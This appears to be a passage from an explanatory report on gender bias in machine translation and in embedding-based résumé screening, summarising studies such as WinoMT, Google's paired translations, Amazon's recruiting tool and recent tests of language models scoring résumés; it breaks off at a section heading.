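Prates, Avelar and Lamb made the first large measurement in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018). They put 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics into simple sentences in 12 languages that don't mark gender in such sentences, including Turkish, Finnish, Japanese and Swahili. The Turkish template was "o bir" followed by the occupation. In April 2018 they translated every sentence into English with Google Translate and counted the pronouns.

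Overall, 58.9% of the translations had a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one. The researchers could not identify a pronoun in the rest. The table's last column, calculated from their figures, gives the female share of the translations with either "he" or "she".

| Occupations | Women among US workers | Male pronoun | Female pronoun | Female share of gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
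| All | 41.3% | 58.9% | 11.8% | 17% |
| Healthcare support | 87.1% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 36% |
| Education and libraries | 73.0% | 53.0% | 23.5% | 31% |
| Office and administrative support | 72.2% | 58.8% | 11.0% | 16% |
| Architecture and engineering | 16.2% | 72.7% | 2.3% | 3% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 61.9% | 8.6% | 12% |

Prates and colleagues concluded that Google Translate produced male pronouns far more often than men's share of the workforce would justify. That holds overall and for most categories, but in construction the share of "she" was higher than the share of women workers. The translator used "she" infrequently in every category, with little variation, though somewhat more often in healthcare and teaching, so it was not simply exaggerating the real differences between occupations.

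The results also depended heavily on the source language. "She" made up 34.4% of the output from Finnish and 2.7% from Turkish, although both were translated into English. A stereotype stored only in the system's English vectors should have affected both languages similarly, so the translated text for each language, or the way the system handled it, must matter too. Some of the variation comes from the sentences themselves. The Basque template had no pronoun, and 58.6% of its translations were neutral. One of the Hungarian examples uses "ápolónő" for "nurse", a word that ends in "nő", meaning "woman", so "she" was the right translation.

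### Google's paired translations

In December 2018, Google Translate began showing both feminine and masculine translations for some text. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) explained that the service had previously shown only one translation, even where both forms were possible, and had "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed". After the change, a user who typed the Turkish phrase "o bir doktor" saw "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". The change covered Turkish phrases and sentences translated into English, and single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish. It began on the website, so users of the phone apps still saw only one translation.

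*Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) described how the feature worked. A classifier trained on thousands of human-rated examples first decided whether a Turkish query was gender-neutral. A list of pronouns would not have been enough, since "Biliyor mu?" contains none and can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?". About 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous. For these, the software requested three translations from the model, one marked feminine, one marked masculine and one unmarked. It then checked that the two gendered versions differed only in gender. If one had "really" where the other had "actually", the user got the single default translation. As a result, the service showed both versions for only about 60% of the queries that should have had them.

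In 2020 Google replaced the Turkish system with a simpler method. As Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, explains, the service now made its ordinary translation first, and a second model rewrote it with the other gender. Google measured the improvement as

bias reduction = (old rate − new rate) / old rate

where the rate is how often the system chooses a gender that the source leaves open. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% to 95%, and for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian it was at least 90%.

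Both methods kept the underlying model's default and offered the alternative next to it, so Google did not have to locate the stereotype in the network or change any word vectors. This works when a person can choose between the translations, but a program that needs a single translation must still select one.

It also doesn't help when the system discards a gender that the source states. More than two years after the launch, Kayser-Bril translated the masculine and feminine forms of 11 occupations between German, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish for *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, an experiment for the organisation AlgorithmWatch. Of 440 translations, 182 were wrong, mostly because a feminine form had become masculine. German "die Präsidentin", a female president, became the masculine "il presidente" in Italian, and "der Krankenpfleger", a male nurse, became the feminine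 "l'infirmière" in French.

Google told Kayser-Bril that it lacked enough translated text for some language pairs and so translated between them through English. The first step turns "Krankenpfleger" into "nurse", which has no gender, so the gender in the second step is a guess. The article's opening example, in which the German for "four female and male historians" became "cuatro historiadores", is less clear because a Spanish masculine plural can include women.

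### The WinoMT test

Both "he" and "she" are correct translations of the pronoun in "o bir doktor", so only the pattern over many sentences reveals a bias. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a test in which most sentences have a right answer. It contains 3,888 English sentences about two people identified by their occupations, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" refers to the doctor, so the Spanish translation should use "la doctora". Half of the sentences with a "he" or "she" cue fit a stereotype and half go against it.

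Software translates each sentence, finds the word that corresponds to the English occupation and identifies its gender from the article or ending. In a check on samples from every system and language, native speakers agreed with the software in 87% of cases and with each other in 90%.

The researchers tested four commercial translators and two academic models, with eight target languages in all. The table shows some results for two of the commercial translators. The stereotype gap is how many points higher a system scored, on a combined measure of precision and recall, when the person's gender fitted the stereotype than when it did not.

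| Target language | Google: correct gender | Google: stereotype gap | Microsoft: correct gender | Microsoft: stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.6% | 26.7 | 44.7% | 29.7 |
| German | 59.4% | 12.5 | 74.1% | 30.2 |
| Hebrew | 53.7% | 37.8 | 48.1% | 32.9 |
| Spanish | 53.1% | 21.3 | 47.3% | 23.2 |
| Russian | 37.7% | 11.4 | 36.8% | 8.5 |

A system that always chose the masculine would have been right 47% of the time, so several of these systems made little or no use of the pronoun. Scores below 47% must also reflect other failures, such as translations in which the software found no gender. Some errors are unavoidable because a few occupation words, such as French "soldat" (soldier), have no feminine form.

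Microsoft's system had the highest accuracy in the study when translating into German, and it did equally well on men and women overall, but its stereotype gap was over 30 points. It translated female nurses and male doctors well and did much worse on male nurses and female doctors. Because the two kinds of error cancelled out, the averages for men and women hid the gap.

Stanovsky and colleagues then added "pretty" before every woman's occupation and "handsome" before every man's. Google's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. In one sentence, Google had translated "the baker" as the masculine "el panadero", even though the pronoun identified the baker as a woman. It used the feminine form when the sentence said "the pretty baker", because the stereotype linking "pretty" with women counteracted the one linking bakers with men.

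### Debiased vectors inside a translator

If stereotyped word vectors caused these errors, less stereotyped vectors should reduce them. *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques* (Escudé Font and Costa-jussà, 2019) tested this with English–Spanish transformers trained on 16.6 million sentence pairs. The baseline's embedding layers started without pretrained vectors. The other versions started with one of three sets: ordinary GloVe vectors, the same vectors after Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender correction, or vectors from a variant of GloVe whose training confines gender to certain dimensions. Each set went into the encoder, the decoder or both, and training could then change the vectors.

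The test sentences followed the pattern "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk", with many occupations. The correct word for "friend" is "amiga" after "her" or "Mary" and "amigo" after "him" or "John". For men, all versions translated "friend" correctly at least 99.9% of the time. The table shows how often they produced "amiga" for women, and their BLEU scores, the standard measure of translation quality.

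| Starting vectors | Where used | After "her" | After "Mary" | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 69.5% | 29.78 |
| GloVe | Encoder | 2.6% | 0.0% | 30.21 |
| GloVe | Decoder | 95.0% | 4.0% | 30.24 |
| GloVe | Both | 100.0% | 90.0% | 30.62 |
| Corrected GloVe | Encoder | 100.0% | 99.5% | 30.16 |
| Corrected GloVe | Decoder | 12.0% | 0.0% | 30.09 |
| Corrected GloVe | Both | 99.9% | 100.0% | 29.95 |
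| Gender-confined GloVe | Encoder | 100.0% | 7.7% | 29.12 |
| Gender-confined GloVe | Decoder | 97.2% | 51.8% | 30.13 |
| Gender-confined GloVe | Both | 99.6% | 56.4% | 30.74 |

The table shows mixed results for debiasing. Correcting the vectors helped greatly in the encoder, but in the decoder it cut accuracy after "her" from 95% to 12%. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà still read the results as a success, because the version with corrected vectors on both sides was right for "Mary" every time, 30 points better than the baseline and 10 better than ordinary GloVe.

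The paper gives one result per version, and each version took days to train, so some of these differences may come from variation between training runs. One printed example also contradicts the table. The version with corrected vectors in the encoder scores 100% after "her", yet its translation for a female refrigeration mechanic contains the masculine "amigo".

Many of the scores are close to 0% or 100% across all the occupations, so the occupation made little difference. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether a system carried gender over from "her" to "friend", and provides less evidence about stereotypes of particular jobs. It does show that the starting vectors can drastically change how a system translates references to women. But the amount of bias in the vectors didn't predict the direction of the change, so an adopter could not have relied on debiased vectors to fix a translation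 system.

### Why visible errors lasted

The version with ordinary GloVe in the encoder nearly always translated the woman's friend as a man, but it had a higher BLEU score than the baseline. A developer choosing between them by BLEU score would have picked the one that was worse for women.

BLEU compares a translation with a human reference by counting shared sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

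Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and B is a penalty for output that is too short. Suppose the reference is "she is a doctor and works at the hospital". An output that begins with "he" but is otherwise identical matches 8 of 9 single words, 7 of 8 pairs, 6 of 7 triples and 5 of 6 sequences of four, for a score of 0.86. An output that keeps "she" but ends with "at a hospital" gets 0.75. Changing the doctor's sex lowers the score less than changing an article, because the first word of a sentence belongs to fewer sequences than a word near the end. Developers calculate BLEU over thousands of sentences, most of which have no ambiguous gender, so gender errors have even less effect on the overall score.

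Scoring against reference translations can even favor a biased system. Savoldi and colleagues point out that general test sets often have the same gender imbalance as the training data. If most of the doctors in a test set are men, a system that always refers to doctors as "he" will usually match the references.

Users could not easily notice what the scores missed. People often use a translator because they can't read one of the two languages, and fluent output gives them no reason to suspect a problem. Even a bilingual reader would find nothing wrong with "he is a doctor" for "o bir doktor", because it is a correct translation. The pattern appears only when someone compares translations about doctors with translations about nurses, which few users have reason to do. Human review didn't reliably help either. Of the 182 wrong translations that Kayser-Bril found, 68 carried Google's "verified"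 label, meaning that several volunteers had approved them.

Google had heard about the masculine default by 2012 but did not introduce paired translations until 2018. In those six years no routine measurement covered the error, so an engineer could improve the system's official score year after year without fixing it.

### Large language models and the Basque benchmarks

By 2026, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had become the leading translation systems. They can use far more context than the older systems, but they show the same two patterns in recent tests.

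In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested three related models on English–Italian: Llama 2, a version with further training on translated text, and TowerInstruct, a version also trained to follow translation instructions. They replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" to see which gender the models use without any cue. Among the translations with a detectable gender, 85% were masculine for Llama 2 and 75% for TowerInstruct.

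They also scored sentences in pairs that differed only in "he" and "she", and counted a pair as correct only if both translations were right. A model that always makes librarians female is right half the time on single sentences but never on pairs. Llama 2 fell from 48.9% on single sentences to 13.1% on pairs, so many of its correct answers were defaults that happened to match the sentence. TowerInstruct reached 36.7% on pairs, slightly less than an older translation model called mBART (38.5%). TowerInstruct's accuracy for women rose from 23.3% to 52.0%, but its accuracy for men fell from 80.8% to 72.9%.

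The researchers also looked inside the models. Further training on translated text made parts of the network give more weight to "she" when translating the occupation, but the translations didn't improve until the instruction training. Although these weights are only indirect evidence of what determines a translation, they suggest that a model can detect the gender cue without using it in the translation. Correcting the model's word vectors would not necessarily fix this fault.

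Attempts to remove the default can also reverse it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) tested a debiased version of the translation model OPUS-MT on a sentence about a mechanic. When the sentence used "she", debiasing raised the number of feminine translations into Ukrainian from 72 of 128 to all 128. But the debiased model also made the mechanic female every time the pronoun was ambiguous. In Spanish, French and Russian, the mechanic remained male when the pronoun was ambiguous.

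The broadest recent comparison uses Basque, which has no grammatical gender and no separate words for "he" and "she". In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences and had 15 systems translate them into Spanish. All but one of the systems also translated them into French. The systems included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Google Translate and the Basque government's own translator. All of them used masculine forms more often than feminine ones for the neutral occupations.

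Murillo and colleagues compared the output with employment figures for the Basque Country. In Spanish, GPT-5 followed the real distribution best, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. A system can rank occupations in the right order and still make nearly all of them masculine, so these correlations don't show whether it defaults to masculine forms. Housekeepers were the most extreme case. Women hold 96.5% of these jobs, but across the systems, masculine forms were about 24 times as common in Spanish as men are in the job, which implies that roughly 85% of the translations were masculine. Nurses were the only occupation that several systems consistently made mostly female.

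This preference is partly grammatical convention, because Spanish and French use the masculine when gender is unknown, and a human translator might do the same. But convention doesn't explain why nurses were translated as women and housekeepers as men. The sentences are artificial, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, so the figures are not conclusive evidence of how the latest systems translate.

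The same study found much less gender bias in translation into Basque. The systems did about equally well on masculine and feminine versions of the same Spanish or English sentences, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Basque doesn't require a translator to choose between "he" and "she", so a system with a strong masculine default can translate into it without the default showing.

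## Embeddings in résumé screening and candidate ranking

A ranked list of job applicants contains no pronouns that could reveal a stereotype, and recruiters usually look only at the top of it. Researchers have therefore had to use experiments to look for bias in hiring software, mostly on systems they built themselves. Much less is known about the tools employers use.

### From a résumé to a shortlist

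A screening tool that uses embeddings first parses the résumé into fields such as job titles and skills, as Textkernel's parser does. It then turns the résumé and the job advertisement into vectors, scores their similarity and sorts the applicants by score. Finally, it applies a cut-off, which may be a minimum score or a fixed number of places.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, describe the first half of this process for applicants to eight American IT firms. They trained word2vec on the résumés, used a dictionary to pick out each applicant's skills, job titles and other job-related words, and averaged their vectors. They used cosine similarity to find pairs of similar résumés for their research, but a tool can compare a résumé with a job advertisement in the same way.

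Newer tools use a text embedding model. Jouanneau and colleagues write that candidate ranking now relies heavily on two designs, the bi-encoder and the cross-encoder. A bi-encoder turns each document into a vector separately, so a company can store the vectors of its résumés and compare them with each new advertisement. A cross-encoder processes the résumé and the advertisement together and scores the pair. This takes much longer, so developers often use a cross-encoder only to reorder the best matches from a bi-encoder. The cross-encoder then never scores applicants whom the bi-encoder ranks too low.

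Companies also have a reason to train these models on their own records. When Jouanneau and colleagues tested one model on real past projects at Malt, the freelance marketplace, an average of 5.5 of the ten freelancers it ranked highest were good matches. After the model was trained on Malt's historical data, the average was 7.2.

Parasurama and Sedoc distinguish two ways that bias can enter résumé screening. The embedding may have picked up stereotypes from general text, so that a job advertisement with masculine wording is more similar to men's résumés. Or the past decisions used for training may have favoured men, and the software can then learn to use anything that reveals gender, such as hobbies or writing style. Correcting the embedding might help with the first problem but probably not with the second.

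### How a small shift changes the shortlist

In a hypothetical case, 20 people apply for a job and the employer interviews the five whose résumés are most similar to the advertisement. An invented embedding has three coordinates, for engineering, management and gender. The advertisement is at (8, 6, −1), where −1 means that its wording leans slightly male. One applicant's résumé is at (6, 8, 1) because she mentions a women's rowing team. If it leaned male to the same degree as the advertisement, it would be at (6, 8, −1).

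All three vectors have a length of √101, so the similarity scores are

male-leaning version: (48 + 48 + 1) / 101 = 0.960

female-leaning version: (48 + 48 − 1) / 101 = 0.941

The other applicants' scores stay the same, but the difference of 0.02 moves her from fifth place to seventh.

| Place | If her résumé leans male | If her résumé leans female |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (interview) | Applicant D, 0.963 | Applicant D, 0.963 |
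| 5 (interview) | Her résumé, 0.960 | Applicant E, 0.955 |
| 6 | Applicant E, 0.955 | Applicant F, 0.948 |
| 7 | Applicant F, 0.948 | Her résumé, 0.941 |

The recruiter gets five suitable people and has no reason to look further. Even a recruiter who opened the full list would see a plausible score of 0.941 next to the applicant's name, and not the score of 0.960, which the software never calculated. An engineer who checked the calculation of 0.941 would find it correct. The applicant knows even less than the recruiter, because she gets a rejection or no answer and doesn't learn her score, the cut-off or who else applied.

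How much a shift matters depends on how widely the scores are spread. Suppose men's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a quarter of the men score above the cut-off. If equally qualified women score 0.005 lower on average, the share of women who pass is

1 − Φ(0.674 + 0.005 / 0.02) = 0.178

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and a quarter of the curve lies above 0.674. A difference in the third decimal place would make men 1.4 times as likely as women to pass. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the same shift would leave women with a 23.5% chance, close to the men's 25%. A tester who reported only the average shift in similarity could not tell these two situations apart.

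Similarity-based rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to gender. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) had language models rewrite real résumés to suit real job postings, then ranked the résumés by similarity as a stand-in for automated screening. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five in a pool of 20. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained material that the original résumé did not support. Correcting or deleting it removed nearly all of the apparent improvement, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places.

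A tester who adds a gender cue to a résumé and sees its rank change needs a comparison, such as how far the résumé moves after a harmless change of wording. If harmless edits move résumés up and down the ranking as far as the gender cue does, the ranking is unreliable for everyone. It is also biased if the gender cue moves résumés mostly in one direction.

### Amazon's experimental recruiting tool

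The best-known case of biased hiring software became public on 10 October 2018, when Reuters published *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Five people familiar with the project told reporter Jeffrey Dastin (2018) that an Amazon team had been building programs to review résumés since 2014. The team was based in Edinburgh and grew to about a dozen people. It wanted software that could search the web for candidates worth recruiting. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

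By 2015, Amazon had realised that its recruiting tool was not treating men and women equally for software developer and other technical jobs. The company had trained the tool's models on résumés submitted to it over ten years, most of them by men. The models penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. According to one source, they also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

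Amazon changed the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random.

Amazon told Dastin that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations when searching for new staff but had never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. The article does not identify anyone who lost a job because of the tool, so the case is good evidence that a company built biased software but weaker evidence that it harmed applicants.

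The link between Amazon's tool and word embeddings is an inference, though people often mention the tool in discussions of biased embeddings. Dastin does not mention embeddings. He describes 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each of which learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. A much simpler model, which adds up a separate weight for each term, could also have penalised "women's".

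The male majority in the data may not be a full explanation either. Imagine that 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company, which hires 10% of the men and 6% of the women. If "women's" appears on a typical sample of the women's résumés and on none of the men's, a model that learns from these decisions would give the word a weight of about

log(0.06 / 0.94) − log(0.10 / 0.90) = −0.55

If the company had hired 10% of each group, the weight would be zero, even though 90% of the applicants were men. But a model that measured how much a résumé resembled a typical past résumé could penalise "women's" simply because the word was rare. Dastin's article doesn't establish which kind of model Amazon used.

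Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that a model that lacks information about a quality that matters for the job can use gender as a substitute if that quality is more common in one gender. The model could then penalise the word "women's" even if the company's past decisions had been fair.

Amazon found the bias by 2015, the year Schmidt published the analysis of professor reviews. Outsiders learned of it about three years later, only because people involved spoke anonymously to Dastin, a reporter. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, and other critics told Dastin that suing an employer over automated hiring could be extremely difficult, because applicants might never know that the employer had used software.

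### Gender cues that remain after editing

Amazon's changes were an early version of a common remedy, which is to remove whatever reveals an applicant's gender and use the software to evaluate the rest. Researchers have since tested how much gender information remains after such editing.

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues collected almost 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. They compared word counts, word embeddings and a neural network that processes words in sequence. They measured bias as the gap in true positive rates, or the share of women in an occupation whom the classifier recognised minus the share of men. The classifiers tended to recognise women less often than men in occupations with few women. Removing names and pronouns narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Since the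 gaps also appeared with word counts, embeddings could not have been the only cause.

Even a modest gap between the rates at which a classifier recognises men and women can worsen an existing imbalance. In a hypothetical group of 800 male and 200 female surgeons, a classifier that recognised 70% of the men and 60% of the women would find 560 men and 120 women. A recruiter using it to search for surgeons would see results that were 17.6% women, although women make up 20% of the group. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test recruiting software, and recognising someone as a surgeon differs from judging whether to hire them.

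Parasurama and Sedoc had 709,000 résumés from applicants who had reported their gender. Men and women often have different jobs, which would make gender easy to guess, so the researchers matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar experience, education and skills. They then trained software to guess gender from the résumés and measured its success by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

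| Removed from the résumés | Method of guessing gender | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weighted words | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Weighted words | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words, such as "waitress" | Weighted words | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Weighted words | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a transformer for long documents | 0.82 |
| The same | word2vec vectors | 0.68 |
| The same | word2vec vectors corrected for gender | 0.67 |

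BigBird could still predict gender well after all three kinds of removal. The most useful words included "scout" and "sergeant" for men, and "ballet" and "wellesley", the name of a women's college, for women. Correcting the word2vec vectors with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method made almost no difference. The method removes one direction from the vectors, but "ballet" and "sergeant" still have different vectors afterwards, so a classifier can learn which résumés contain them.

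Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the most revealing words in stages, up to 40,000 of them, and BigBird's AUC eventually fell to 0.54. But once it fell below about 0.70, a separate model that predicted which applicants the employers had called back became less accurate. The low AUCs may also understate how much the résumés still revealed, because the researchers did not retrain BigBird after each deletion. A model trained on the shortened résumés might have found other cues.

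Newer embeddings have the same problem. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles. Each profile has a short biography in two versions, one without names, pronouns and titles. They trained a small neural network to predict gender from the biography's vector together with details such as education and languages. Half of the profiles are of women, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives six of the nine results.

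| Embedding | Type | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Word vectors, averaged | 98.5% | 74.5% |
| GloVe | Word vectors, averaged | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| BERT | Transformer, word outputs averaged | 99.0% | 77.4% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Text embedding model | 98.4% | 74.9% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Text embedding model | 99.2% | 76.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Text embedding model | 99.5% | 80.2% |

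Replacing GloVe with OpenAI's larger model would not remove the remaining gender cues and might make them slightly easier to use. Some of these cues may be facts that an employer needs, such as a career in a mostly female field. Parasurama and Sedoc matched men and women by experience and skills, but Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did not.

The 80% figure also comes from a network that the researchers trained to find gender. A tool that only compares résumés with advertisements by cosine similarity has no such training, so the cues may have little effect on its rankings. The risk is greater when a company trains a model on past decisions that favoured men, because using the cues can improve the model's predictions.

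Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also tried to suppress gender during training. In this method, one shared part of a neural network feeds two others, which predict an applicant's suitability score and gender. The objective is

L = L(score) + λ L(gender)

where each L is a prediction error and λ sets the importance of gender. Training adjusts the gender part to guess better, but reverses the adjustment when it reaches the shared part, which therefore learns to make guessing harder. This improved fairness mainly for the unedited biographies. The researchers concluded that the method can supplement the editing of text but cannot replace it.

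The researchers deliberately trained the network on gender-biased scores, because employers rarely have unbiased ones. When the scores are biased, higher accuracy can mean that a model copies the bias more closely. An employer who chose a model by how well it predicted past decisions could pick the most discriminatory one.

Isley and colleagues measured how much of such a bias a model would inherit. They used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle, with résumés, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation. They turned the documents into vectors with text-embedding-3-large, leaving out the separate field for gender. A simple model could still identify applicants' gender with an AUC of 99.6%. Names in the documents and pronouns in the letters help explain this result, which Isley and colleagues did not find surprising.

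Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers added an average of b points to men's scores, subtracted b from women's, and trained models to predict the altered scores. To measure bias, they made male and female versions of the same application by changing its names, pronouns and similar cues. The expected gap between the two versions is

bias = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

The 0.91 is the increase in the model's estimated probability that the applicant is a man when the male version replaces the female one. If the embedding contained no gender cues, it would be 0 and the model would reproduce none of the added bias. At b = 1, men have an unfair advantage of 2 points, of which the model reproduces 1.82. Adding the −0.64 leaves men 1.18 points ahead, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17.

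The −0.64 is the researchers' estimate of the bias against men in a model trained on the original scores, with a wide margin of error of ±0.56. When Isley and colleagues gave a model more information, including how past students had performed, the bias almost disappeared. They concluded that the officers' decisions were probably fair and that the first model had relied on gender in place of the missing information. They offer this as an alternative explanation for Amazon's tool.

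The applications were real, but the discrimination was artificial, and the university did not use these models to admit anyone.

### Names on otherwise identical résumés

A more direct way to test a ranking tool is to change the name on a résumé and see whether the résumé's score changes. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, did this with names typical of Black and white men and women. They took more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations and used three text embedding models to select the most similar résumés for each job. This resembles the search for "John" and "Mary" that Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined in 2016.

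The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%. Black men did worst, and in some comparisons were at a disadvantage in every test. These percentages count statistical tests, each covering many résumés, so a small but consistent preference can produce a high percentage. The 85.1% figure doesn't mean that 85% of white applicants beat equally qualified Black ones.

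Wilson and Caliskan also found that a résumé's length and how often a name appears in text affected the results. When word vectors are averaged, a name supplies a tenth of the vector for a ten-word profile but only a five-hundredth of the vector for a 500-word résumé. Text embedding models combine words in a more complicated way, but a name can still matter more when the text is shorter. A company that tested only full résumés might therefore miss a bias in a tool that searches short profiles.

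An article from Brookings, an American think tank, describes the study as a simulation of résumé screening. The University of Washington wrote in its announcement of the results, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), that an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use some automation in hiring. That figure covers every kind of automation, so it doesn't show how many companies rank applicants with these models or any other embeddings.

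Jouanneau and colleagues note that Wilson and Caliskan did not measure how well the models found suitable candidates, so an employer could not use the results to choose a model that was both fair and accurate. Malt's own test measured this but did not vary names, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

### The PNAS study of 35,280 generated résumés

Employers can also ask a large language model to score résumés instead of comparing vectors. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 16 November 2026, tested six such models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), the models first wrote 35,280 résumés for men and women in 98 occupations, which works out to 60 per model in each occupation. They then scored the applicants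 and recommended salaries.

The average difference between men's and women's scores was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. A company that checked only the overall average would have found almost no difference. In a comment for SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), the business school professor Carlos Carrasco Farré suggested that these opposite effects explain why earlier studies had contradicted each other.

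An earlier summary of the project, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), gave a different impression. It reported simply that leading language models discriminated against women, particularly in male-dominated occupations. By 2026 the study covered newer models, so the change could be due to the models or to how the researchers analysed them.

The difference of 2.7% became more serious at the cut-off. In a simulation of the first round of selection, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. An employer would struggle to notice this from its own records. If 25% of men and 20.2% of women passed, the number of applicants needed from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5% significance level, would be about

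7.84 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.202 × 0.798) / 0.048² ≈ 1,190

The employer would need 1,190 men and 1,190 women applying for the same kind of job, in occupations where few applicants are women. It would also have to rule out real differences in qualifications, a step the experiment avoided by assigning gender at random.

Part of the bias came from the writing, in which the models more often described women as friendly and willing to help colleagues. Even with names, pronouns and other direct references to gender removed, a classifier could tell with 81% accuracy whether a model had written a résumé for a man or a woman. The rest came from the scoring, because the models could rate the same résumé differently when only the stated gender changed. Both biases could therefore hurt a woman who used one of these models to write her résumé if the employer also used one to assess it.

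Simple instructions did not solve the problem. Carrasco Farré reports that asking the models to be gender-neutral changed very little, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. Giving the models more detail about an applicant's education and experience reduced the differences in wording but not the bias in scoring.

On average, the models also recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. When gender was implied by a name rather than stated, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 showed the opposite pattern. Results from one model, or from one way of revealing gender, may therefore not apply to another.

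Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the résumés did not belong to real applicants and that the experiments did not track any employer's decisions. The study tested language models that followed written instructions, so it also doesn't show how a tool that ranks résumés by vector similarity would behave.

### Evidence from tools in use

Employers and vendors rarely let outsiders examine a working tool. Jouanneau and colleagues say that vendors' claims about fairness are often vague. LinkedIn is a partial exception. Parasurama and Sedoc cite a 2019 paper by Sahin Cem Geyik and colleagues on LinkedIn Recruiter, which adjusts search results to give the list of candidates a certain gender distribution. This adjustment can correct a skewed ranking without anyone finding out whether the skew came from an embedding, past decisions or the pool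 of candidates.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms, and found racial disparities in individual positions that did not show up in the vendor's combined data. It is the largest outside study of a hiring tool in use, but it did not involve résumé embeddings.

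## What a bias score on a component says about the product

Outsiders can rarely test a working hiring tool, but anyone can download a file of word vectors and score it for stereotypes in an afternoon. That score would be useful if it predicted how the finished product treats people. In 2018, Prates and colleagues reasoned from a component to a product in this way. A correction had made the Google News vectors produce fewer stereotyped analogies, so they suggested that a similar technique could remove gender bias from Google Translate.

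That reasoning assumes that more biased vectors make more biased products, and that correcting the vectors corrects the product. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, noted that about a third of research papers on bias in language software dealt with embeddings, but they knew of no study that had confirmed the assumption.

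### Comparing component and product scores

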